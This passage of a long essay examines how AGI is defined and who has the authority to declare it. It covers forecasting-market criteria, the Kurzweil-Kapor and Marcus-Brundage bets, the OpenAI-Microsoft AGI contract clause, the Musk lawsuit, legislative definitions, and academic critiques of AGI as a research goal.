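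The archived pages leave important details unspecified, such as how much the judges knew about the human contestants. In old transcripts, judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schemas, so Metaculus's administrators concluded that the test needed reasonably well-informed judges who were trying to expose the machine. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the requirement was not in the question's original wording. Such judges could also expose many commercial models by asking for something the developer has trained them to refuse, and such a refusal has little to do with intelligence.

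Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended entirely on the prize's organisers. It opened in September 2021, about two years after the last contest. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", most likely because nobody was left to award the medal. The weakly general question avoided this outcome only because it requires a test of the same *type*, which someone else could still organise.

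### The stronger question

Metaculus also has a stricter question about the first "general" AI system, and its median forecast moved from June 2033 in October 2025 to 8 November 2030 in 2026. Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, copied Metaculus's conditions for its own question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which contestants can send images and audio as well as text, and judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. It must also control a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Finally, it must pass two written tests, one of programming and one of knowledge in many subjects, the second of which requires an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject.

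The 75% minimum looks objective, but a system that knew virology perfectly could fail it because some of the knowledge test's official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Aryo Gema and colleagues, 2024) checked a sample of the test's questions and found errors in 57% of those on virology. If such a system failed, someone would have to choose between applying the rule as written and doing what its author obviously intended.

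The reverse problem came up over a bet between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader thought the two men should treat the bet as settled, at least in spirit, if an OpenAI model reached gold standard on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that the rules required a system built before the contest. The disagreement stopped mattering when AI systems reached gold standard on the 2025 problems.

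Metaculus's stricter question can also resolve without a public test. A "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the conditions is enough on its own, if Metaculus finds it credible. Brockman's announcement in September did not qualify because he made no claim about the four conditions. A committee of the question's author and two AI experts can also decide by majority vote.

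Even then, some people would not accept the result. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets traders bet on whether the system that meets Metaculus's criteria will really be AGI. Traders put the chance that the criteria would prove too weak at 76%, but the market was tiny, so the figure means little. The rule for settling the bets is more informative, because the test of the written criteria is whether one person, the market's creator, feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

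### Markets without an author

Between 2023 and 2025, a Manifold user called RemNi created AGI markets with deadlines running to 2048. The description defined AGI as a system that could "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". It mentioned abilities such as learning quickly and from experience, but set no test. RemNi later deleted the account, leaving nobody to say what the description meant.

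The traders tried to agree on criteria in the comments on *Will we get AGI before 2026?*. One of the site's moderators proposed copying the rules of a prominent market that used a long Turing test with expert judges. Several traders objected that they had bet against AGI because RemNi's description did not depend on a Turing test. Others preferred a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company and do a job from a computer. One trader answered that such a worker might be useful without learning quickly, so it would not meet the original description.

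The moderator thought everyone at least agreed that an AGI would have to pass a demanding Turing test. A trader disagreed even with this, arguing that many people would fail if the judges seriously suspected them of being machines. The moderator also disclosed a large bet against AGI arriving soon and worried about appearing biased. Naming a neutral judge at the start would have removed that conflict of interest, which no wording of the criteria could have done.

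Traders could not agree on a definition but were nearly unanimous about the outcome, since the price of the 2026 market was only 1.1%. The gaps in the description will matter more for the later deadlines. Leaving the decision to unnamed authorities is no better. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased.

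### Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, Kapor argued that people learn mostly from physical and emotional experience that nobody writes down, so a clever judge would detect a machine that had learned from books. Kurzweil replied that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without human-level intelligence. Language models trained on text have since fooled ordinary judges in 15-minute conversations, which counts against Kapor's argument but does not decide the bet.

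The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) explains in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much more demanding. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

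The ranking rule involves a lot of luck. If the judges cannot tell the contestants apart and rank them at random, the computer has a 9 in 16 chance (about 56%) of passing a trial. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. On the ranking alone, such a computer would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three trials and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee that runs the bet could easily fix this, but it should do so before anyone sees a result.

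That committee is the agreement's great strength. Each man appoints a member, and the two members choose a third. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, must appoint someone who represents his views. RemNi's markets had no such arrangement. But the committee also picks the judges, and Jones and Bergen's results suggest that this choice could decide the outcome.

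Some of the rules' wording already looks odd. To keep out cyborgs, they exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, even "externally". Read literally, this might disqualify a judge who uses a chatbot at work, though the committee would presumably ignore that reading.

Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed the Turing test. He examined its conversation and found it lacking. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. More have followed, including *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), about two language models that convinced people they were human. The bet remains open because it requires its own test. In late 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that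 a machine would pass in time.

### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus first offered his criteria for AGI to Elon Musk as the terms of a bet. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) recount that supporters raised the stake to $500,000 and that Musk never replied. Such criteria bind no one until someone takes the other side of the bet, as Miles Brundage did at the end of 2024.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten specified tasks by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident to expect to come out ahead. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

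Four of the tasks are things that ordinary adults can do, or nearly so:

- follow a new film, including the jokes and the plot twists
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
- write engaging obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two tasks require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on robots.

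The two men agreed in advance that AI could fail at most two tasks, so Brundage cannot win without at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. No scoring program can recognise Pulitzer calibre, so the agreement leaves the hardest judgements to a panel of judges, who have broad discretion and can take months to decide. They can also decide whether the systems that succeed are general enough, since a separate machine for each of the ten tasks would not count.

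According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On 2 September 2026, the day before Astra's launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. That was one party's opinion, and later results have made it harder to defend. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, which is relevant to the video-game task, although those games are far simpler than most commercial ones.

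The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is plainly strong enough to count as a great discovery. But the terms require "little or no human involvement", so the panel would have to decide how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. The panel does not have to rule until after the deadline.

### The AI effect

Someone who loses a bet about machines can pay and still deny that the machines are intelligent. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat every human at chess would have general intelligence and not be just a chess program. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Arguing against Kapor, Kurzweil mentions that Kasparov had found Deep Blue's play indistinguishable from a human master's.

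Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had believed. This change was reasonable, though people who complain about the AI effect would call it moving the goalposts. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation, and people could see that without assuming that machines cannot think.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, because answering them seemed to require common sense. By 2019 machines scored above 90% on them. Marcus and four other researchers then argued in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that machines had done this without acquiring reliable common sense.

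Some of the sentences had an obvious weakness. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can match "they" to the lions simply because "lion" and "predator" often occur together. Researchers made a larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out many such giveaways, but later models did well on that too. Unless critics find a new flaw, these repeated successes should count for something, even if each test was imperfect.

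A less flattering explanation of the AI effect is that people want to keep a special place for humans. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin investigated a similar idea in *The AI Effect* (2023). In their experiments, people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as being moral or having a personality, as more essential to being human than other participants did.

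However, those ratings concern what makes someone human, and a person could change them without changing their view of intelligence. Participants may also have thought they were being asked how people differ from machines, in which case it makes sense to mention something other than language after reading about machines that use it. The experiments show that people can change what they consider distinctively human after reading such news, but not whether a critic who rejects a particular test is protecting human pride or has found a real flaw.

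### Standards that came down

People have also relaxed the requirements for AGI. In 2023 Shane Legg defined it as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and thought it was not far off. Marcus accused him of lowering the standard, which he compared to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. A year earlier Marcus had proposed that AGI should have "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and by his account nobody had objected, including Legg. Marcus argued that a useful machine has to be dependable, and that nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average person at arithmetic.

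Legg thought the standard was moving in the other direction. Some people now wanted one so high that most humans would fail it, he said, and he took this as a sign of progress. Marcus's bets support that observation, since two of the five tasks he offered Musk were beyond ordinary people. But Marcus had set those tasks in 2022, so he could truthfully answer that he had not changed them.

Marcus also made Legg's definition sound weaker than it was by paraphrasing it as beating average untrained people on "many" tasks. Legg had written "virtually all", a much harder condition for machines with uneven abilities to meet. But Legg's definition does clearly set a lower standard in one respect, because it requires no expert skill.

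### When a change is fair

Changing a standard after a surprising result is reasonable if people had presented the old test as evidence of an ability, not as its definition. They should also be able to demonstrate the old test's flaw to someone who likes the result. The new standard should apply to everyone's future claims without cancelling anything already won. By these criteria, Hofstadter was right to change his mind about chess, but he would still have owed money to anyone who had won a bet with him about it. ARC Prize can likewise retire each version of its test because it said in advance that a full score would not prove AGI.

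Marcus and Brundage's agreement has already been changed once in this way. The original task required a system to translate "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. Marcus and Brundage softened it after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. A short proof may rely on hundreds of pages of earlier results that nobody has yet put into a computer-readable library. The new version uses only proofs whose background is already in such libraries, or within a limited number of pages of them. The system must get 20 out of 20 papers right.

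The revision was fair. Marcus and Brundage had called success on the tasks "strong evidence" of generality, not a definition of it. Litt's concern is sound whether or not any machine can do the task, and Marcus accepted the change even though it makes winning easier for Brundage. But Marcus and Brundage left the page limit as "TBA", and whoever sets it after seeing a system's attempts could decide the result. The demand for a perfect score is also severe. A system that translated 95% of such papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

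Legg's 2023 definition does less well. He had a good reason for it that did not depend on any machine's performance, since a test of human-level intelligence should not exclude most humans. But Marcus's 2022 standard was a definition of AGI, not a test that had turned out to measure it badly, so Legg was proposing a different goal, which Marcus never agreed to. Legg was entitled to do that and stated his terms clearly, but a system that meets them does not necessarily meet Marcus's.

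## Who has the authority to declare that AGI has arrived

Marcus and Brundage's bet binds only two people, and at most $20,000 will go to charity. From 2019 to 2026, far more depended on the term "AGI" in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI, so someone needed the power to decide when that had happened.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

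When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from then to its end. The contract stayed secret until it became an exhibit in a trial in 2026. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This definition nearly matches the one in OpenAI's charter and leaves the same doubts about which work counts and what "most" means.

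OpenAI dealt with those doubts by having the six members of its nonprofit board decide when the company had attained AGI, as VentureBeat reported in November 2023. They included Greg Brockman, who announced the AGI era three years later, and Helen Toner, who now argues that common definitions of AGI differ widely. Within days of the report, the board dismissed Sam Altman, he returned, and all but one of the six lost their seats, which left a mostly new board to apply the same definition.

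In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains how a ruling can be final without being infallible. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling stands even if it is wrong, but spectators can still call it wrong because the scorer had a rule to apply. Hart contrasts this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. OpenAI's board was like the scorer in an ordinary game. Its declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's licence for new systems, but would still have been wrong if the system did not outperform people at most valuable work.

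OpenAI's board also had an interest in whether AGI was declared. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried the board would declare it prematurely. Siegler calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest, even though the board had to consult Microsoft before declaring AGI.

In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a financial test. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* says a model must actually generate this profit. That version is easier to check because accountants can verify past profits, while judging what a system is able to earn requires a prediction. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, so AGI was a long way off under either version.

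The $100 billion threshold is sensible as a contract term. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the threshold protected them from losing their rights before its systems could earn them that much. The two companies picked a standard for a purpose, as the conventional view recommends. It would be absurd as a theory of intelligence, since a company can make $100 billion from telephones.

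OpenAI (2025) announced the next version of its agreement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless, and would now include models built after AGI.

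| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition left out of the announcement | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
| April 2026 | No AGI condition in the announced terms | Nobody |

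The panel would have reduced the conflict of interest because it could reject a declaration that OpenAI made too early, but it would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI built AGI and didn't announce it. OpenAI also didn't say in its announcement who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them or what standard they would use. Siegler asked how a panel could define AGI when the companies themselves could not.

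On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they replaced both. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies can now be licensed too. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported the same. Brockman confirmed this in September when he said that the term no longer had contractual consequences.

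Two companies with expert legal advice had tried a definition, a sum of money and a panel before they settled for a date. OpenAI said one reason was greater predictability. That is good evidence that the AGI condition was inconvenient, but not that nobody could have applied it, since the companies also wanted other changes, such as letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. A date also cannot keep the most powerful technology out of a commercial licence, which was part of the clause's purpose.

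The change also affects how much weight Brockman's announcement deserves. If he had declared AGI on OpenAI's behalf in March, the company might have stopped paying Microsoft, but only after a panel had checked the claim. By September, a declaration no longer needed a panel's review, but it also could no longer end the payments, which removes one motive for a false claim.

### What Musk asked a court to decide

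Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024) reprints the part of his federal complaint that concerns AGI. Musk asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void. If the licence was valid, he wanted the court to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later language models were AGI and therefore not covered by it. The defendants denied that the models were AGI.

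A few months earlier, Musk had told an interviewer that AGI would probably arrive within two years if it meant being smarter than the smartest human. This did not strictly contradict his case, because the contract defined AGI differently. But he used a demanding standard for his forecast and needed a very lenient reading of the contract's definition to win. The defendants' denial that GPT-4 was AGI also served their interests, but it was more plausible. GPT-4 later scored only 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

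The court never ruled on the question. By the time of the trial, only two claims remained, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, and the jury's verdict on them would be advisory (Fortune, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information, and told the lawyers that it was not a trial on the safety risks of AI, according to ABC News. On 18 May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed both claims (Fortune, 2026). His lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* says the verdict was about timing, not purpose.

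A court ruling on AGI would have had limited reach. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables, because the law taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. The justices accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit, but ruled that they were vegetables under the tax law, since people serve them with dinner and not as dessert. The importer lost, but the ruling didn't change how botanists classified tomatoes. Similarly, if Musk had won, Microsoft might have lost its rights to GPT-4, but Marcus would have had no reason to change his mind about whether it was AGI.

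### Definitions in law

Legislators can avoid part of this problem by listing abilities. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Officials could then act against a system without proving that it was superintelligent, though they would still need a test for each trait.

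The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the ban would reach systems people already use. If so, the bill is much broader than its name suggests. Its supporters could reply that a precursor ban has to apply early to work, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who would not have crashed. People can debate whether the risks justify applying the ban that early without agreeing on what superintelligence means.

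The European Union took another approach in its AI Act of 2024. The act defines "general-purpose" models as those that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is nearly as vague as most definitions of AGI. But it also presumes that a model is capable enough to require stricter duties if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. This threshold doesn't measure intelligence, and efficient models can fall below it, but developers and officials can calculate whether a model exceeds it before they agree on anything else.

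Governments can also change what AI is called without changing the rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (November 2026). The new name covers all AI, which would include a program that sorts an agency's mail.

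A president can tell agencies what to write, so this was a proper use of authority, but it gave no machine a new ability. Federal documents from October 2026 onwards would nevertheless appear to contain plenty of evidence that superintelligence had arrived.

### Critics of AGI as a goal

Contracts and statutes show who had the power to define AGI on particular occasions. Several researchers argue more broadly that the power to define it is always political. *Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, classified definitions of AGI and human-level AI to bring out their assumptions. It found several kinds of disagreement, including over how much generality, if any, is desirable. It concluded that definitions often present choices about values as technical ones, and that the people AI affects should take part in those choices.

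Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further. Their paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume they share a goal.
- Bad science: vague concepts make it easy to interpret almost any result as progress.
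- Presumed neutrality: researchers treat political or ethical choices as purely technical.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers adopt.
- Generality debt: developers put off deciding what a system is for by calling it general.
- Normalised exclusion: many communities and disciplines have no say in the goals.

The second trap is the most relevant to announcements of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish exploratory research from research that tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. Someone can explore a new model, notice that it does well at games, and then present this as confirmation that it is generally intelligent. The vaguer the hypothesis, the harder this is to catch. The paper also lists eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, from the variety of a system's tasks to whether its performance surprises people.

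"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" argues that OpenAI's definition is an example of a goal lottery because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic value. The paper is also doubtful about ARC, which in its view was meant to encourage new approaches but has become another contest for the top score. It makes an exception for Morris and colleagues, who discuss the disagreements about AGI openly.

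Most of this concerns what researchers should aim for, and a person could accept all of it and still ask whether Astra meets a given definition. The proposed replacement is also weaker than the criticism. The paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings if the field needs one unifying goal, but people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as about AGI. The paper's main recommendation, to pursue several specific goals, avoids that difficulty.

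In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a mixture of technologies, and that it makes people overestimate what software can do. They prefer to speak of automation, and to ask what goes into a system, what comes out, who evaluated it and who benefits.

They also object to where the idea of general intelligence comes from. One of their examples is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of AGI. The first version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement by 52 academics. The academics had published it during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book notorious for its claims about race and IQ, and their statement also made claims about differences between groups. The Microsoft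 researchers later removed the citation.

This history is a good reason to check what else the researchers borrowed, but it does not show that the definition is wrong. The definition describes an ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience, and many people who despise *The Bell Curve* would describe intelligence in much the same way. To reject the definition, a critic has to find a fault in what it includes or leaves out.

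### A framework for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones tries to turn such criticism into a procedure. The framework, DAF-AGI, appeared in June 2026 and has two parts. The first scores a definition's suitability for settling public claims on five criteria. The scores are ordinal, so they rank definitions without measuring the distance between them. The second part, a "governance audit", covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it.

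Aguilera Briones grouped definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, then tested one claim against each group. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family of definitions | What counts | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks well | Certified |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence about labour |
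| Capability ontology | A place in a classification of capabilities | Not certified |
| Psychometric | A profile of mental abilities | Not certified |
| Skill acquisition | Learning new skills efficiently | Not certified |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects the yes-or-no question | No verdict |

The exercise shows that one set of facts can produce several verdicts. The pattern is less surprising than it looks because the claim is about performance on "many" tasks. A claim about how fast a system learns would probably have done better with the skill-acquisition family and worse with the others. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, so the table can't be used to judge today's systems.

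Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and acknowledges that the framework still needs independent trials. These trials matter because if two independent scorers ranked the same definitions differently, the five criteria would become another source of dispute. The audit is more useful for now because most of its questions have factual answers.

In the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the two companies wrote the definition of AGI, and both had money at stake. A panel would certify that AGI had arrived, but outsiders could not check its work because the announcement left out the definition. Only the companies could revise the terms, and they did so within six months. The panel might still have reached the right verdict, but outsiders would have had little reason to trust it.

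### What an interest can and cannot show

Aguilera Briones accepts that an author's profiting from a criterion does not make it false. It does make the criterion less independent, and so less suitable as a public standard. The report *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* shows why motives are a poor guide to verdicts. Its authors worked for Microsoft, which stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived but also gained from excitement about GPT-4. Someone could have predicted either conclusion from Microsoft's interests.

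Interests have a clearer effect on which evidence people present, as drug trials show. In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. When a drug company had paid for the trial, the overall result favoured that company's drug 90% of the time. Their paper is titled *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Nobody had to invent data to get these contradictory results. Heres and colleagues found room for bias in the choice of doses and patients, the statistics, and the wording of the conclusions.

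AI companies have similar choices. For example, OpenAI chose to compare Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with an older model's score from a different harness, and both scores were accurate.

Choosing which test results to report can strongly affect whether a system appears to be AGI. Suppose a system falls well short of AGI but has a 10% chance of passing each of ten proposed tests, through luck or special preparation. If the tests are independent, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing at least one, and its developer can announce that result. A critic can be just as selective about a system that is AGI, because even with a 90% chance of passing each test, it has a 65% chance of failing at least one. Real tests overlap, so the true figures would usually be lower, but in both cases the remedy is to ask for all ten results.

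A speaker's stake in the claim is therefore a reason to look for tests they left out, but not to reject the one they cited. Naming the test beforehand also helps, because nobody can then choose it for its result.

### Slezak and the sociologists

Some sociologists would find this too modest. David Bloor and others, who developed the "strong programme" in Edinburgh in the 1970s, argued that sociologists should explain true scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause as false ones, including social causes. In 1989 the Australian philosopher Peter Slezak argued in the journal Social Studies of Science that computer programs had refuted this view by discovering important scientific laws in complete isolation from society.

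His main evidence was BACON, a family of programs by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues. One version looked for a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun (D) and the time they take to go round it (P). BACON followed simple rules. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other. If one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them. If a result stayed constant, it reported a law. With modern figures, in units that make both of the Earth's values 1, the search goes like this:

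| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

BACON, a program with no social or career motives, derives Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the sun (D) and orbital periods (P). D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

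Harry Collins, who had described the experimenter's regress, replied that BACON was not isolated, because people had chosen the two columns of numbers, removed everything irrelevant, and recognised the output as a law. Kepler, by contrast, had to find out for himself which quantities mattered. Augustine Brannigan, another sociologist, argued that something becomes a discovery only when a community treats it as one. Steve Woolgar's reply, written as a coffee-house conversation, treated the claim that machines make discoveries as itself something for sociologists to study.

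Slezak needed a case free of all social influence, which is very hard to find, and Collins was right that BACON was not one. But the reply leaves much of Slezak's argument intact, because once people had supplied the columns, their interests had no further effect on the answer. A rival of Kepler's who ran the program hoping for a different law would still have got D³/P². Brannigan's point concerns who gets credit for a discovery, and whether BACON gets credit doesn't affect which law the planets follow.

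Machines have since taken over more of the steps that Collins assigned to people. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, a computer checked every line. People still chose the problem and had to make sure that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. They can also argue about how much credit belongs to Alpöge, but those arguments could not make the proof invalid.

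This supports the measurement view less than Slezak might have hoped. Mathematicians agree on what makes a step in a proof valid, but people have no agreed way to infer from a brilliant proof that the system that found it is generally intelligent. The sociologists' arguments are strongest against that inference and weak against the results themselves.

### Panels, public standards and dropping the word

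An independent panel is the easiest remedy to arrange, and it works best with detailed instructions. The committee for Kurzweil and Kapor's bet has rules for the length of the interviews and for its own membership. OpenAI and Microsoft announced a panel but published no comparable rules. Even a well-run panel binds only those who agreed to accept its verdict, and they can agree to abolish the panel.

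A public standard could bind more people. Aguilera Briones wants governments to have "definitional sovereignty", the ability to challenge, certify and revise definitions that they would otherwise import from companies. Organic food labeling suggests what this might achieve. American states and private certifiers had different rules for organic food until national standards took full effect in 2002. Shoppers can now find out what the official label requires. Some farmers still think that vegetables grown in water, without soil, should not qualify, and in 2018 they started their own additional label.

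A standard for AGI could similarly stop a company from advertising AGI without a test, even if philosophers still disputed the concept. It would be harder to maintain than a food standard, because developers would train their models to pass. Companies would also try to influence the committee that wrote it. Aguilera Briones mentions research on how industries capture such committees, so giving the task to a public body would not by itself make the definition independent.

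People can avoid both problems by dropping the term "AGI" when they can name what they need instead. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that a goal like this was more useful than a definition of AGI that tried to satisfy everyone. People could still argue about "true" and "researcher", but much less than about "general intelligence". Bender and Hanna, who disagree with Altman about most things, would also prefer that people say what a system automates.

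Some existing promises still depend on the term AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Willison found unchanged since at least March 2019, commits the company to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter gives no outside body the power to decide when the conditions have been met. If OpenAI drops the term, it will have to rewrite the promise in terms of particular abilities, or nobody will be able to tell when it applies.
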